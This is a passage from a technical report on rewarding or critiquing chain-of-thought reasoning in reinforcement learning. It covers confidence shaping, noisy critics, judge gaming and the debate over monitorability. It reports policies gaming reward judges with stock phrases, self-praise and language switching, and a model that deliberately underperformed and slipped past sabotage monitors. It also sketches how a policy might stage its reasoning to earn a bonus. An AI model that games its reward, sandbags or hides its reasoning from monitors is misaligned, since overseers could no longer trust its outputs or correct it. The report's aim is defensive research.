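That second comparison undercuts Gai and colleagues' main use of the theory. They attribute the large gain on hard Countdown to low accessibility, but they measured the easy version as about equally accessible, and it gained only 2.2 points. One simpler explanation is that the easy version had less room to improve. Another is that many groups on the hard version probably contained no right answer and gave GRPO nothing to learn from, since ordinary training left 76% of those problems unsolved even after 128 attempts.

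The measure of accessibility also has a flaw. It is the average of the weighted sum, without η, at an early checkpoint, and traces that never find the answer score 0, the same as traces that had it from the start. A weak checkpoint will therefore look prematurely confident because it fails. The same problem affects the final scores on hard Countdown, which fell from −0.018 to −0.298. Dividing by accuracy roughly corrects for this, assuming that failed traces contributed nothing. The average for successful traces then goes from about −0.09 to −0.49, so shaping does seem to have changed how the policy reached its answers.

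Even before reinforcement learning, the share of prematurely confident traces on chemistry questions rose with model size, from Qwen3-1.7B to the 4B model and again to the 8B model. Gai and colleagues treat this as a weakness that grows with scale and say that larger models benefit more from shaping. But larger models also know more chemistry, and the gains on science (4.1, 2.9 and 5.8 points) don't rise steadily with size.

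### Delaying the answer for show

Since the bonus depends on forced answers, a policy might earn it by changing those answers without reasoning any better. Suppose the policy can answer a question correctly without any reasoning. If it reasons normally, every forced answer is correct and *P* is 0. If it starts with a plausible wrong value, follows it for a while and then "notices" the mistake, the shares might be 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. *P* is then −0.4, so the policy earns a bonus even though it didn't need the detour to reach the answer.

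Such an opening could well work, since the false sentences that Zhou and colleagues planted changed many forced answers but few final ones. The probe at 0% has the largest positive weight in the scoring vector, but it can't prevent the trick because it comes before any of the reasoning. All responses to a question get roughly the same share there, so the weight doesn't favour one response over another.

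Models have gamed simple measures of their reasoning traces before. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) cites a study in which models penalized for word count learned to reason in Chinese.

Gai and colleagues report no test of whether the policy withholds an answer it already has so that its confidence appears to build, and nobody else appears to have published one. Withholding can't explain most of their Countdown results, because it doesn't help the policy solve more puzzles. The risk is greater on multiple-choice science questions, where the policy often has the answer from the start.

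A related experiment trained models directly on measures of faithfulness, meaning how far the answer depends on the written reasoning. One of them, early answering, measures how much cutting the reasoning short changes the answer. If the models had only learned to satisfy that measure, the other measures should not have changed. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports one set of results in which training on early answering raised that measure by 0.029 and a measure based on the model's stored knowledge by 0.033, while two others, based on inserted mistakes and on paraphrasing, fell slightly. In a case described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), early answering itself rose by only 0.003, with an interval that included zero. These effects are small, and neither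 paper looked for staged reasoning.

In the theory behind PACR, Yoon and colleagues prove that correct reasoning steps do not, on average, lower the model's confidence in the right answer. But the proof concerns steps written by a model that has been given the answer, so confidence can also rise when the reasoning is written to fit a known answer.

Developers could check for delay with a measure they don't train on. *LIFT* (2025) trains on a different signal and keeps truncation as an independent check. Progressive confidence shaping would need another check, such as reading the answer from the model's activations. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) used activation probes alongside forced answers on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. If, after shaping, probes could read the answer at 20% of the trace while forced answers stayed wrong until 60%, the policy would probably be delaying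 its answer.

Forced answers can also overstate how confident a model was early on. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes go on reasoning after someone inserts the marker that ends it. With one method of stopping early, this happened in 34% of QwQ-32B's responses on average, but in only 1% of Qwen3-14B's. It happened more often when the cut removed more of the trace. An early probe can therefore record an answer that the model reached *after* the cut, making the model look prematurely confident. Reading the probability of the answer directly, as Gai and colleagues did for mathematics and science, avoids this.

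### The conflict with training for short reasoning

Long traces take a lot of compute, so many developers train models to stop sooner. *S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) does this with almost the same probes but the opposite reward. The policy writes one full trace, and the method cuts it at eight random points and forces an answer at each. The earliest correct answer earns 1, each later correct answer earns half as much as the previous one, and wrong answers earn 0. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward.

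The table applies both rules to the same invented traces, using the six cuts from progressive confidence shaping.

| Share correct at each cut | Shaping bonus, η = 1 | S-GRPO advantage for stopping at the first right answer | S-GRPO advantage for the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | +0.67 | −0.30 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | +0.69 | −0.19 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | +0.83 | +0.83 |

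S-GRPO discourages continuing to the end of the trace when the answer was ready sooner, but progressive confidence shaping never directly rewards stopping. It can reward padding, because it cuts the trace at percentages of its length. A trace that ends as soon as it reaches the answer gets a bonus of 0.5, as in the last row. If the policy keeps writing until the trace is twice as long, the answer arrives at the halfway point and the bonus rises to 0.9. Gai and colleagues don't report whether traces grew longer.

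Stopping early did little harm to accuracy in S-GRPO's tests. Across four models and five benchmarks, S-GRPO shortened responses by 35% to 61% and raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 6.1 points over the untrained models. Ordinary GRPO also achieved much of the largest gain, and S-GRPO's accuracy was only 0.1 to 2.0 points higher than ordinary GRPO's, but its traces were far shorter. Dai and colleagues also tested a plain length penalty, which lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points for one model and raised it for the other three.

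Length penalties seem to reduce accuracy most on hard problems. Bao, Wang and colleagues, in *Time-Frequency Token Advantage Clipping for Training Efficient Large Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen3-8B with three methods that penalize length. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to between 91.5% and 92.8% on MATH-500, and from 67.3% to between 58.0% and 61.9% on the much harder AIME 2025.

How much reasoning a model can safely skip varies in the same way. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning when an activation probe showed that the answer had settled. This saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU, a test that relies largely on recall, but only up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, and accuracy stayed similar on each.

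Developers could therefore use the probe at 0% to decide which reward applies. They could reward the policy for stopping if it answers correctly with no reasoning, and otherwise for confidence that builds during the reasoning. This would also remove the incentive to stage a detour in its reasoning on questions it can answer without any. However, it might give the policy an incentive to fail the first probe. Nobody appears to have tried combining the two rewards.

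## How much critic error training can tolerate

A critic that reads traces will make mistakes. Suppose it reads 1,000 traces, 100 of which commit prematurely. It catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900, so 80 of its flags are right and 90 are wrong.

Penalising flagged traces during training still favours sound traces on average, even though more than half of the flags are false. If each flag deducts one point, a prematurely committed trace loses 0.8 points on average and a sound one loses 0.1, a difference of 0.7 points.

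### Random errors

That difference has a name, Youden's index or *J*, and Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a theory of noisy rewards around it. Their terms need translating, because they study verifiers that approve answers. Their "false positive" is a bad response that earns the reward, which here is a fault the critic misses. For this critic,

$$J = 1 - \text{share of faults missed} - \text{share of sound traces flagged} = 1 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.7$$

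The theory assumes random errors, where the critic's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the trace is sound or faulty. If an unflagged trace earns a reward of 1 and a flagged one earns 0, the average advantage under GRPO is *J*/σ higher for sound traces than for faulty ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

| Faulty traces per 1,000 | Right flags | False flags | Gap in advantage, this critic | Gap in advantage, perfect critic |
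|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 1.86 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 2.20 | 7.14 |

When faults are rare, six out of seven flags are wrong, but the gap still favours sound traces. The critic achieves 56% of a perfect critic's gap in the first row and 31% in the second.

Rad and colleagues show that the sign of *J* determines the outcome in their model. If *J* is above zero, the share of bad responses shrinks towards zero, and noise affects only how fast this happens. If *J* is zero, nothing improves, and if it is below zero, the bad responses take over. They found the same boundary at zero in experiments that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial noise.

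False alarms slow training most near the end. Cutting the remaining faults tenfold then takes about three times as many total updates if the critic raises no false alarms, and ten times as many if it raises any.

Most experiments with random noise fit this theory, with some serious exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed (*J* = 0.2), compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, where the theory predicts slower learning. In another study, which fixed the length of training and penalised drift from the starting model, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. If a developer can't train for longer, slower learning will mean lower accuracy.

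In one experiment, missed faults also did more damage than false alarms. Rad and colleagues held *J* at 0.3 and found 14.6% accuracy when most errors were wrong programs accepted and 16.0% when most were right programs rejected, compared with 20.8% without noise.

If developers know the error rates, they can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adjust the training update to undo the expected effect of the verifier's errors. One of their two corrections needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects good answers. They estimate this rate during training by having a second model recheck some of the rejections. A second model could recheck a critic's flags in the same way. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gain with real verifiers was 1.2 to 2.8 points, and nobody has tested the correction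 on errors that a policy can exploit.

### Errors the policy can learn to cause

Suppose the critic tends to treat the phrase "one might object" as a sign that the trace has considered an objection. It flags 80% of prematurely committed traces that lack the phrase, but only 20% of those that contain it. It flags 10% of sound traces with or without the phrase.

| Trace | Average penalty without the phrase | Average penalty with the phrase |
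|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Commits prematurely | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A policy that commits prematurely can gain 0.7 points by reasoning properly or 0.6 by adding three words. Once it has added the words, it can gain only another 0.1 by reasoning properly.

The phrase has its biggest advantage on questions where the policy hardly ever reasons well. Suppose all 16 responses to a question commit prematurely and eight of them contain the phrase. A perfect critic would give all 16 the same reward, so GRPO would get no training signal from them. With the flawed critic, the average advantage is +0.6 for responses with the phrase and −0.6 for those without, so GRPO strongly reinforces the phrase.

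In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to a verifier to test how they affect training. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can compute. In separate runs, they reversed rewards at random or made the verifier accept any response that contained a certain word. Moderate random noise delayed training but had little effect on the models' final performance.

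The accepted words did lasting harm, and how much depended on the word. When "Certainly" earned the reward, the model began its responses with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but stopped improving too soon. When "python" earned the reward, the model wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate verifier.

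Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger *t* would get from an accurate verifier:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

*S* is the set of responses with the trigger and *A*\* is the true advantage. If two of four responses are sound, their true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears in both sound responses and one faulty one, *C* is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. In runs with different three-token triggers, those with a negative *C* led to collapse if they were common and died out if they were rare. Triggers with a positive *C* led to an early plateau even if they were rare at first, because they spread along with the good responses.

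The phrase "One might object" is probably more common in careful traces than in careless ones, so its *C* should be positive. As a result, the policy will probably improve for a while and then stall, and a developer could easily mistake the stall for the limit of the method.

A verifier that makes fewer errors before training can still lead to a worse result. In another run, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the true one, and training stalled. When Egashira and colleagues accepted only the answers on one side of the true answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended worse because this verifier pushed the model to guess consistently too high or consistently too low.

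Systematic false alarms mostly delayed training, since the policy could learn to avoid them, though not always in a useful way. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 switched to Chinese, and OLMo 3 confused the language detector by repeating English words.

Models don't always exploit errors of this kind. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied ordinary unit tests that let some wrong programs through. Training did not make such programs more common, as the theory predicts when *J* is well above zero. But close to half of the reward that slipped past the tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few tasks whose weak tests the developers could have identified in advance. The result may also not carry over to critics, because exploiting a gap in a test usually requires a particular wrong program, while a stock phrase that fools a critic works on every question.

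### Policies that learned to please their judges

Critics have gamed their own rewards in training, for example by repeating one criticism many times. In the following cases, the policy gamed the judge instead.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school maths problems without an answer key. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in training with the true answers.

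When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The policy had begun filling its solutions with sentences such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeating the answer over and over. They then averaged the verdicts of four different models, three of them frozen. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found wording that most of the judges accepted.

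In further runs, Rentschler and Roberts found that it helped to show the judge the correct answer on a random share of the prompts. Accuracy stayed stable with answers on 10% of the prompts and slipped only slightly with answers on 1%.

Surprisingly, 1% was nearly enough, perhaps partly because the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "yes". Late in training, that probability might be between 0.95 and 0.99 for every response to an ordinary prompt, so the rewards would differ by at most about 0.04. On a prompt where the judge can see the answer, a wrong response might get 0.001 and a right one 0.99, a difference of 6.9 in reward. The method does not divide by the standard deviation, so each of those few prompts would affect training far more than an ordinary one. If this is right, 1% might not be enough with yes-or-no rewards under the original GRPO formula, which would remove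 most of that difference.

The same work contains one of the better arguments for rewarding reasoning. The policy saw the correct answer with each training question, but a random wrong answer with each test question. Models trained on the answer key, or on whether the answer was correct, learned to justify whatever answer they received. A model trained on whether the solution "logically" led from the question to an answer solved over 80% of the test problems despite the wrong hint. So a judge of reasoning can discourage a model from working backwards from an answer, at least when training ends before the policy learns to fool the judge.

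*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar problem in a larger system. Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model to predict what a terminal, website or phone would show after an action, and a language model judge scored each prediction on five qualities. The trained model learned to insert praise for itself into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions.

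The team responded by computing part of the reward with programs that checked the prediction, telling the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fixed, and removing the model's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction. The last measure can't be used with a critic of reasoning, which has to read the reasoning to judge it.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a judge's grades can drift from those of a stronger judge. Qwen3 models were trained on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same responses to a separate set of questions.

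With the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the scores from the training judge and the stronger judge both rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. By then, the policy's science responses all ran to the length limit and were mostly headings and placeholder lists.

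The stronger judge can also be wrong, and it could have biases of its own. But a fixed bias would not explain why its score fell while the training judge's score rose, and the responses themselves support its verdict. The training judge's mistakes were also almost all too lenient. It often credited criteria that the stronger judge rejected, while the reverse happened for at most 3.1% of criteria.

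These figures show why a positive *J* is not enough. Over the last 200 steps on science, the stronger judge gave the responses an average score of 50.4%, and the training judge wrongly credited about 37% of all criteria. The training judge therefore approved roughly three quarters of the criteria that the responses failed and nearly all of those they met, so *J* was about 0.25. With random errors of that size, the responses should have kept improving, though slowly.

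### Remedies and what they cost

**Known answers on some prompts** are supported by the best evidence, but Egashira and colleagues found limits. Replacing the faulty verifier with an accurate one at every tenth step was enough to turn the plateau into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required the accurate verifier at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

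An answer key can't reveal premature commitment, but truncation probing could be used instead. Forcing 110 short answers from each trace in a 1% sample would add only about one short generation per trace, averaged over all traces. This is a proposal, and the experiments above all used known answers.

**A small weight for the critic** limits the damage but does not change what the policy learns. If the critic's points count for a tenth, the phrase saves 0.06 points instead of 0.6 and proper reasoning saves 0.07 instead of 0.7, so the phrase remains nearly as attractive. With a small weight, pleasing the critic can't make up for a wrong answer, but the policy also gets a weaker training signal about reasoning. StraTA's agents did best on the shopping task with a penalty of 0.1. Developers have to apply the weight after GRPO's normalisation, or it may not stay small. A small weight may not be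 practical where few answers are checkable. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gave its judge nine times as much weight in the reward as its checking programs.

**Retraining the critic** on the policy's latest traces removes the tricks that the policy has already found. In a study covered by Gupta and Joshi, researchers trained a judge to reject the short strings that had fooled it. False approvals fell from an average of 655 per training run to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Each round of retraining also needs new labels and makes scores from before and after it hard to compare, because a lower average may mean that the policy got worse or that the critic became stricter.

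**An independent judge** that never contributes to the reward can reveal the problem but can't fix it. The stronger judge that Yang and colleagues used costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so they could afford it only for periodic checks. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, and 12.7% of that, about $330,000, went on grading. At those proportions, grading 1% of the responses again with a judge that costs 20 times as much would add 2.5% to the total. Using that judge for all the grading would multiply the total by 3.4.

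An outside judge can be fooled too. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that was trained against a reasoning judge and fooled both that judge and the stronger one meant to audit it. People should therefore read a sample of what the outside judge approves.

**Varying the criteria** is the remedy that takes the fewest resources. Yang and colleagues left out a random part of the criteria at each step, so a shortcut that satisfied one criterion was rewarded only some of the time. All responses to a prompt need the same criteria, or their scores can't be compared. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

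| Criteria left out | Medical, best score | Medical, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The method slowed the decline without stopping it, and it hardly changed the best score on medical questions. Each row comes from one run per subject. Leaving out 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, because a near-copy that remains can keep rewarding the same shortcut. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses had the opposite effect and lowered the average medical score to 27.0.

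A critic of reasoning could check for a different selection of faults at each step. This would not help if the phrase "one might object" makes the critic miss all of them.

**Early stopping** keeps the best version of the policy, which in the medical run would have meant stopping at about step 240 of 600. This saves compute, but the policy misses any further gains a better reward could have produced, and the critic remains as easy to exploit as before. Choosing when to stop also requires an independent measure, because the critic's score keeps rising.

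### Tests to pass before the verdicts become a reward

Developers should first measure how often the critic misses faults and how often it raises false alarms, using traces from the policy it will judge. Overall accuracy is not enough when most traces are sound. The labels have to come from people, probes or another independent source. If one trace in ten is faulty, developers would need to check about 1,000 randomly chosen traces to find 100 faults, and an estimated catch rate of 80% would still have a margin of error of plus or minus eight percentage points. Developers should also break the results down by type of question, because *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found its errors concentrated in a few tasks.

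Next, they should edit traces in ways that leave the reasoning unchanged and see whether the verdicts change. They could add "one might object", praise the argument, lengthen it, or reword it. Because the test compares each trace with its own edited copy, 50 faulty traces would be enough to show a fall in flags from 80% to 20% clearly. Rewording is worth including because Gupta and Joshi report a study in which 43% of the reward gained by a policy trained against a step-by-step judge disappeared when the researchers rephrased its responses. The edits should also include absurd ones. In another study, a judge gave undeserved credit for stock openings, which led the policy to produce little except the words "Thought Process:".

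Edits only cover tricks that somebody has thought of. The most important test is therefore to let a policy look for them, by training a copy of it against the critic and then measuring the critic again on the traces that this copy writes. Suppose the copy has not removed a single fault but now uses the phrase in 90 of its 100 prematurely committed traces:

| | Before training | After training against the critic |
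|---|---|---|
| Prematurely committed traces | 100 | 100 |
| Faults caught | 80 | 26 |
| False alarms | 90 | 90 |
| Total flags | 170 | 116 |
| *J* | 0.70 | 0.16 |

The labelled traces show that the critic now misses three out of four faults. It also raises almost a third fewer flags, which would look like progress to anyone who watched only the reward. Truncation probes could supply some of the labels, because training did not reward the copy for fooling them.

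The trial has to be long enough for the policy to find a weakness in the critic. Gupta and Joshi review work in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A 50-step trial would have missed all six, and the declines that Yang and colleagues measured began after 200 steps or more.

One trial may not be enough either. In one of the surveyed studies, the policy collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed. Developers would miss a weakness like that half the time with one trial, and one time in eight with three. The copy should also be as capable as the policy developers intend to train, because a weaker model may never write the phrase that triggers the critic's error.

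## Whether to grade the chain of thought at all

Some AI safety researchers object to grading the chain of thought even if the critic is accurate. People read it to find out whether the model is misbehaving, and rewarding how the reasoning looks could make it less useful for this.

### The objection

The argument has three premises:

1. Overseers learn what a model is doing partly by reading its chain of thought.
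2. Training changes whatever the reward depends on.
3. A model can often change what it writes without changing what it does.

If all three hold, a model trained on how its reasoning looks may remove the signs of a fault without fixing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves the plan out.

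Experiments published in 2025 found that penalising bad intentions in the chain of thought can teach a model to hide them and go on misbehaving. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and admits it in its reasoning on 80 of them. After developers penalise every admission, the model cheats on 60 tasks and admits it on 6. Cheating has fallen by 40%, but the number of cases that a reader of the reasoning would miss has risen from 20 to 54.

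Training against a critic that looks for premature commitment could discourage useful admissions. A model might write, "I recognise this problem, and the answer is 42", and then produce a derivation. From the first sentence, the reader can tell that the answer may not depend on the derivation. The critic would correctly flag this trace, but the policy could avoid the flag by leaving that sentence out.

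The first premise is only partly true, since traces can already fail to show when the model formed its answer. But an imperfect source of information is still worth protecting. The third premise is the weakest because it depends on the task. A model has to write out its working if it can't solve the problem otherwise, but it may not need to write down a short plan to cheat.

### What developers do

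OpenAI's policy is to try not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. In its May 2026 post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it called direct grading one of the clearest risks to monitorability, and disclosed that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning to automated graders in some of the training of its recent models. It presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agreed with the analysis. These findings offer some reassurance about accidental grading, but they are much weaker evidence about a critic that scores the reasoning on purpose throughout a run.

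In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines that cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, and OpenAI believes developers should have to produce this kind of documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that under one guideline automated graders should not be able to see the model's reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring.

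OpenAI does let monitors read the reasoning. These monitors can alert a person or stop a run, but their verdicts do not feed into the reward. Under the guideline, a critic like those described in earlier sections could flag premature commitment for researchers to investigate, but it could not lower the trace's score.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, also describes a decrease in monitorability relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

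OpenAI adds that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the weak point in the third premise. The overview does not explain the decrease, so it does not show how grading affects a chain of thought or what a ban on grading preserves.

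Developers can also lose the ability to read a model's reasoning even if they never grade it. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its computation without producing text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its precedent and going further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

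Other developers have also left the reasoning ungraded, but for reasons other than protecting monitorability. DeepSeek did so with R1-Zero to leave the model free to explore, and Alibaba's Qwen team did so to stop the model it was training from gaming the judge.

### What each design grades

The objection does not apply equally to every method in this report, because the methods reward different things.

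| Design | What the reward depends on | How far the objection applies |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric rewards (Mang and colleagues) | The reasoning itself | Directly |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, proof | A proof written for a reader | Indirectly |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, self-analysis | The model's written account of faults in its proof | Directly to that account, indirectly to the private reasoning |
| Progressive confidence shaping | Answers forced at points along the trace | Not to the wording, but the policy could learn to delay its answer |

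A proof has to persuade a reader who can't see how the author found it, so a critic can grade it without seeing the private reasoning. But the same weights write both texts, so a policy that learns to sound certain in its proofs may start to sound certain in its private reasoning too. The graded self-analysis is also limited, because a generator that earns points for agreeing with the verifier learns to report the faults the verifier would find, and an overseer can't rely on it to report any others.

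This suggests a way to train against ignored counter-arguments while leaving the chain of thought alone. The critic could read only the final answer and object if it doesn't mention how many people were cycling. Training would then push the policy to include objections that come up in its reasoning but that it currently leaves out of its answer. This can't work for premature commitment, because a finished answer doesn't show when the model settled on it, so developers have to use either the chain of thought or probes to detect that fault.

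Using the critic to filter training data still puts some pressure on the chain of thought, though less than a reward would, because a model that imitates only the traces a critic approved learns what approved traces look like. OpenAI's guidelines don't cover this kind of filtering, since they concern reinforcement learning.

### Whether shaping made models more open

Gai and colleagues respond experimentally to the objection. They argue that a model that works out its answer as it writes should also show what influenced that answer, while a model that commits early tends to be swayed by outside influences without mentioning them. If so, training against premature confidence should make the reasoning *more* informative.

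They tested this by adding a misleading hint to each mathematics question, such as a wrong answer attributed to an authority figure or presented as restricted data. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO to one trained with progressive confidence shaping, and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Test set | Ordinary GRPO | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
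| AIME | 15.2% | 22.2% |
| GSM-Hard (school mathematics with harder numbers) | 5.4% | 8.2% |

Both rates rose by about half, from a low starting point. After shaping, the detector still found no acknowledgement in 78% of the AIME traces and 92% of the GSM-Hard traces.

However, a model may leave the hint out of its chain of thought because it solved the problem without using it, rather than to conceal its influence. The measure doesn't separate out the traces that matter most, those in which the hint changed the answer. It counts a trace as open if it mentions the hint, whether or not the model then follows it.

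The detector also uses a broad definition of a mention. It searches for text patterns, such as "professor", "the hint" or "expected answer". When the hint is an equation, copying the whole equation into the working counts as an acknowledgement. A model could therefore use the planted equation without stating where it came from, which is close to the behaviour the test is supposed to expose, and the detector would still record that the model acknowledged the hint.

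Gai and colleagues checked 50 flagged traces by hand and found that more than 95% were flagged correctly. False alarms at that rate could not explain the gap on AIME. But the paper gives no figure for missed acknowledgements, and the two models may phrase their acknowledgements differently. If both models had actually acknowledged the hint in 25% of traces, a detector that detected 61% of one model's acknowledgements and 89% of the other's would produce the published gap. The paper also gives two values for this model's shaping coefficient, 0.5 and 1.0, so the strength of the adjustment is unclear.

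The result is at most mild evidence that a reward based on probes did not make the reasoning less open. It can't be extended to critics that read the text, because the shaping reward never depended on what the model mentioned, so the policy had no incentive to hide a hint. The test also used harmless mathematics questions, and a model may behave differently when admitting something would lower its reward.

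### Reasoning that no longer does any work

The objection also assumes that an ungraded chain of thought stays connected to the answer, but that connection can be lost even when training rewards only outcomes. Some researchers call what remains "vestigial reasoning", after organs that have lost their function.

This can happen because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever accompanied a reward, useful or not. Suppose a model learns to decide loan applications under a hidden and perverse rule that applicants who are heavily in debt should be approved. The model writes 16 responses about one such applicant. Eight mention the debt, and most of these argue sensibly against the loan, so only two approve it, which is the right answer under the rule. The other eight discuss the applicant's job, and four of them approve.

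When six of 16 responses are right, GRPO gives each right response an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The responses that mention the debt have an average advantage of −0.26, and those that don't average +0.26. Training therefore teaches the model to stop writing about debt, although debt decides the answer. The model can still learn the rule, because the same updates also strengthen the link between indebted applicants and approval. Even though nobody graded the text, the model ends up writing about employment history while basing its decisions on debt.

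In an informal experiment with loan decisions, a trained model mostly gave the same answers when it had to skip its reasoning. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that replacing certain steps in a trace made almost no difference to accuracy.

A length penalty would probably remove much of this text, since ordinary outcome rewards don't discourage it. But the penalty also rewards the model for how its reasoning looks. On a task the model can do without written reasoning, the penalty could remove the trace altogether, including any clues about what the model considered. It might also train the model to pack more meaning into fewer words, making the remaining text harder to read.

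Vestigial reasoning weakens the case for leaving the chain of thought alone, because an ungraded trace can still mislead, but it doesn't much strengthen the case for a critic. If the text no longer affects the answer, a critic can train the policy to write better paragraphs about employment history without changing its decisions. Developers could check for this before training by deleting or replacing the reasoning and seeing whether the answers change.

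### Deliberative credit assignment

*Deliberative Credit Assignment* proposes a way to reward only the reasoning that contributed to the answer. It is still theoretical, and its planned experiments would begin with mathematical word problems.

The policy writes its reasoning and answer, and only the answer determines whether there is a reward. A separate reviewer model then divides the reasoning into steps and works out which ones contributed to the solution. Only tokens in those steps receive the reward. In a second version, the reviewer removes the useless steps and the policy trains on the edited text. Several outside reviewers would have to agree.

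The proposal's main argument is that grading the chain of thought would favour faithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that shows the considerations the model actually used. The reviewer sees only the text, so it can reliably credit the steps that solved the problem only if the text is faithful. Otherwise it credits the wrong steps and the model learns less. Because faithful models would learn faster, developers would have a commercial reason to want them.

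It isn't clear that this pressure would exist within a single training run. If a faithful trace and an unfaithful one both reach the right answer, they earn the same reward. The model may learn more from the faithful one, but the algorithm does not reinforce a trace for being easier to learn from. The argument works better as a prediction about competition between models, where those that learned faster would win.

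In the first version of the proposal, as described, a policy could still gain by fooling the reviewer. The reviewer is meant to change only how the reward is distributed, not its size, but the total isn't guaranteed to stay fixed. Suppose two correct traces each have 400 tokens, and the reviewer marks 100 as useful in one and 300 in the other. If every useful token earns one point, the totals are 100 and 300. Dividing a fixed reward among the useful tokens would make the totals equal, but training would still make the credited text more likely. A stock phrase that reviewers mistake for a useful step would therefore spread, even without increasing the total reward.

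A harder problem is that the reviewer has to judge from the text which steps mattered, and vestigial reasoning can look useful. *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 study cited in the proposal, measured the influence of individual steps by regenerating the reasoning from different points. Developers could check a sample of the reviewer's judgements with a similar test. It would take more computation than reading the text, but it would measure each step's effect on the answer.

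## Critics for questions without an answer key

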